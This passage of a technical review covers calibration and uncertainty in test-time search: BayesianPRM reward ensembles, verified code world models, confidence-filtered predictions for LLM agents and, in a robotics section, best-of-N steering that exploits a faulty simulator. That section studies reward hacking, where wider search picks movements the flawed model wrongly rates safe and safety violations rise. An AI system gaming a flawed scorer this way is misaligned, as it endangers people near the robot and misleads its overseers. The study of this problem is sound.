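the average of 1 − (1 − p_m)^N is at least C.

Suppose that p is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, and that C is 0.9. Using the average value, 0.5, would give 4 samples, but averaging over the two cases gives 16, so uncertainty again leads to more search. The final answer is still selected by the uncalibrated score, so calibration does not affect which sampled answer is chosen.

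### BayesianPRM

The method of Qiao and colleagues, BayesianPRM, does change the scores that rank the answers. It puts 20 small output networks, or heads, on one shared model. Each head has its own fixed random network added to its output, which stops the heads from becoming identical. The final score is a weighted average of the heads' scores, r₁ to r₂₀, with weights

α_m ∝ exp(ℓ_m/β₁ − r_m/β₂).

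The first term favours heads that fit the data. If K of n continuations from a step succeeded, ℓ_m is the log-probability of that result when each continuation succeeds with probability r_m. A new step has no such count during a search, so a small network trained on held-out data predicts this part of the weights from the text's hidden state and the heads' scores.

The second term shifts weight towards the heads with lower scores. A very large β₂ removes this effect, and a β₂ near zero leaves only the lowest score, so the rule lies between the mean and the minimum of an ensemble. The experiments used a β₂ of 0.05, which is fairly strict. At that value, three equally reliable heads with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 give a result of 0.604, although their mean is 0.767.

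Qiao and colleagues intend the second term to correct for the switch from a strong language model to a weak one, but it can do so only where the heads disagree. In the pens problem, all the heads would learn from the strong model's continuations, so they might score the false step 0.67, 0.65 and 0.63. The reweighted score would be 0.645, still far above the base model's true chance of 0.1. All the heads share this error, and the second term does not depend on the model that will do the search.

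The experiments used best-of-16 on four sets of questions about pictures, with InternVL3-8B generating the answers. The table shows average accuracy across the four sets and includes tests that removed one term at a time.

| Selection | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One response | 51.8% |
| Most common answer | 54.3% |
| Ordinary process reward model | 55.0% |
| Plain mean of the heads | 55.4% |
| Reliability term only | 55.7% |
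| Conservative term only | 55.9% |
| Both terms | 56.5% |

Removing the conservative term lowered accuracy on every set, by 0.57 to 1.11 points. These drops are close to the standard deviations between training runs, which were 0.5 to 1.1 points. The drop on every set suggests that the effect is real but small. One set also needed a weaker conservative term than the others for the best accuracy. The study tested only N = 16, so it can't show whether the term delays or prevents a decline at larger N.

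A separate comparison is more informative about the mismatch because the search model, InternVL3-8B, wrote the continuations for the held-out calibration data. Calibrating on these data reduced BayesianPRM's Brier score from 0.173 to 0.123, but best-of-16 accuracy rose only from 56.5% to 56.75%. Quantile regression on the same data reached 56.0%, this time using the calibrated scores to choose the answer. Temperature scaling, which applies one rule to all the scores, reached 54.5%. Corrections that depend on the text therefore seem to improve the ranking enough to add one or two points of accuracy, but a large improvement in calibration may hardly change which answer is chosen.

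### Planning through predicted states

When an agent acts in an environment, the rollout model has to predict what each action will do. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) tested how much harm a poor prediction can do, using a small simulation of a software team with a backlog, technical debt and bugs. The agent's score after 12 steps is the amount of work shipped minus the number of bugs and half the debt. At each step the planner tries every short sequence of actions in its model of the environment and carries out the first action of the best sequence.

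| Planner | Score |
|---|---|
| Three steps ahead, true rules | 7.5 |
| Three steps ahead, verified code | 7.5 |
| Simple rule, no model | 5.0 |
| Random actions | 3.8 |
| Two steps ahead, states predicted by a language model | 0.0 |

For the verified code, a language model wrote the environment's rules as a program, which had to pass automatic checks before the planner used it. In the last row, a language model with 7 billion parameters predicted every state directly from the same written rules, and planning with it was worse than acting at random.

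If the predictions had been pure noise, the agent would have chosen roughly at random and scored around 3.8. Its score of 0.0 suggests that the errors consistently favoured bad actions. But when the program could not read a state from the language model's reply, it assumed that the action had changed nothing, which would have made useful actions look pointless if it happened often for them. Schwoebel and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not separate false predictions from unreadable ones. The search with the language model also went only two steps ahead because predictions were slow (86 seconds per episode), and the verified code was not tested at that depth. The result shows that imagined states can do harm, but one small environment and one small model are not enough to estimate how often.

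Small errors build up quickly in such rollouts. If each prediction is independently wrong with probability ε, a rollout of t steps is entirely right with probability (1 − ε)^t. The language model got 40% to 50% of single transitions right, so it would predict two steps correctly only 16% to 25% of the time. In three test environments, it made at least one error in each of 24 rollouts of 20 steps, whereas the verified programs completed all 24 without error.

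Single-step accuracy is still a poor guide to how well planning will work. In a wider comparison, two simulators trained on 10,000 recorded transitions predicted 75% and 70% of test transitions exactly. Planning scored 5.6 with the first and −2.6 with the second. The outcome probably depends on whether the errors make bad actions look good, which average accuracy over transitions does not measure.

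Verified code removes the uncertainty instead of penalising it, but it requires someone to state the rules. Programs written by the 7-billion-parameter model predicted every test transition correctly with 4 interacting rules, but 53% of transitions with 8 rules and 15% with 16. The automatic checks test whether a program runs and respects certain constraints, but not whether it follows the intended rules.

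### Showing the agent only confident predictions

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, let an agent see a prediction only when the rollout model is confident in it. The agent first drafts an action. The rollout model, which is a language model, then predicts what the agent would observe next, using similar past transitions and rules learned from earlier mistakes. Its confidence is the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the tokens of its prediction. If this confidence reaches a threshold, the agent sees the prediction before making its final choice, and otherwise it chooses without one.

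The tests used ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and ScienceWorld, a set of simple science tasks. The table averages the success rates over both environments and two agent designs. A task counts as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

| Language model | No predictions | All predictions | Confident predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 34.2% | 36.2% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56.2% | 53.1% | 56.1% |

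In all eight combinations of model, environment and agent, filtering the predictions worked better than showing all of them. Filtering also beat showing no predictions in all four combinations with Gemma, but in only two of the four with GPT-5.4-mini. For GPT-5.4-mini, the stronger model, the filter mostly undid the harm the predictions had caused. Each environment has only about 100 tasks, so many of these differences amount to a few tasks.

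Other rollout models did much more harm. With one of the agents, a model that predicts a variable number of steps ahead reduced GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on ALFWorld from 50.0% to 30.6%.

Like MOReL's halting rule, the filter uses a cut-off. MOReL gives uncertain actions a low value so that the policy avoids them, whereas the filter just hides the prediction from the agent, which may still take the action. The filter also covers a single step, so it can't stop errors from building up over a long plan. Token probability is only an indirect measure of epistemic uncertainty. It can be low because a correct prediction could be worded in many ways, and high when the language model is wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that confidence correlated with accuracy in their tests, but they warn that this may differ for other models and environments.

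### Faulty physics in robot planning

Evidence from robotics shows more directly how a wider search exploits a faulty simulator, although it does not involve text. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, a robot's control model proposed N short sequences of movements. A physics simulator predicted the result of each over five control steps, and the robot carried out the one with the best combined score for safety and progress. The researchers deliberately added errors to this simulator but not to the environment where the robot acted.

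In one group of tasks that involved people, the faulty simulator made the arm respond too strongly to commands. The robot safely completed 82% of episodes with N = 30 but 70% with N = 75, and the share of episodes with a safety violation rose from 10% to 18%. The researchers ran only 50 episodes for each N, so the drop in safe completions is six episodes, and they chose this group because it showed the effect.

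Over all 60 tasks and three kinds of fault, a larger search still helped. Increasing the number of candidates from one to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0% and reduced violations from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an accurate simulator, the figures were 49.8% and 4.5%. The faulty simulators therefore gave about half of the accurate simulator's gain in safe completion but only a fifth of its reduction in violations.

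The researchers also counted how often the robot chose an unsafe movement that the simulator had predicted to be safe. In one test, they added noise to the predicted positions of objects and let the robot choose only among movements that looked safe. The number of such mistakes rose from 95 with 5 candidate movements to 161 with 75 in the same situations. A stricter safety rule would not have caught them, because the predictions contained no sign of danger. Checking for disagreement with a second, differently built simulator might have caught them, but the study did not test this.

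Soft best-of-N, which chooses at random but gives higher-scoring candidates better odds, raised safe completion with 75 candidates from 47.8% to 52.2% when the simulated arm was too responsive, and from 48.7% to 53.0% when it was not responsive enough. Both results are slightly higher than the 49.8% that ordinary best-of-N achieved with an accurate simulator. These differences could be due to chance, but they suggest that the randomness may have helped for some reason other than the faulty physics. For instance, even an accurate simulator predicted only five control steps ahead, so the highest-scoring movement was not always the best one for the whole task.

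### Penalties and halts for imagined text

There is very little evidence on whether MOPO's penalty or MOReL's halting rule would work with language model rollouts. None of the experiments above subtracts a simulator's uncertainty from the imagined reward or ends an imagined run when several simulators disagree. The confidence filter comes closest, but it withholds a single prediction and does not discourage the action.

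Disagreement between simulators is harder to measure in text than in robot positions. Two predictions can use different words for the same state, or almost the same words for states that differ in one crucial fact, such as whether an item is in stock. Zhang and colleagues convert observations into short statements, such as "apple 1, in, fridge 1", to compare a prediction with what happened. The same method could be used to compare the predictions of several simulators with each other.

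One result suggests that disagreement can detect errors well when the simulators are programs. Schwoebel and colleagues had a language model write the same rules as code several times and compared each program's predictions with the majority's. Across 900 comparisons, disagreement with the majority identified every error and raised no false alarms. They did not use this signal in planning, and they warn that it would fail if most programs misread an ambiguous rule in the same way.

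False alarms would be a particular problem for halting, because a long plan has to pass the check at every step. If the check wrongly stops 5% of accurate steps, independently, a good plan of 5 steps survives 77% of the time and one of 20 steps only 36%. A gradual penalty would not rule such plans out, but it would lower the scores of long plans more than those of short ones. A fair test would therefore vary the length of the plans and compare both methods with planning that ignores uncertainty and with acting without a simulator. It would also need to record both the predicted and the real reward, to show whether the planner was exploiting the simulator's errors or only planning less well because of them.
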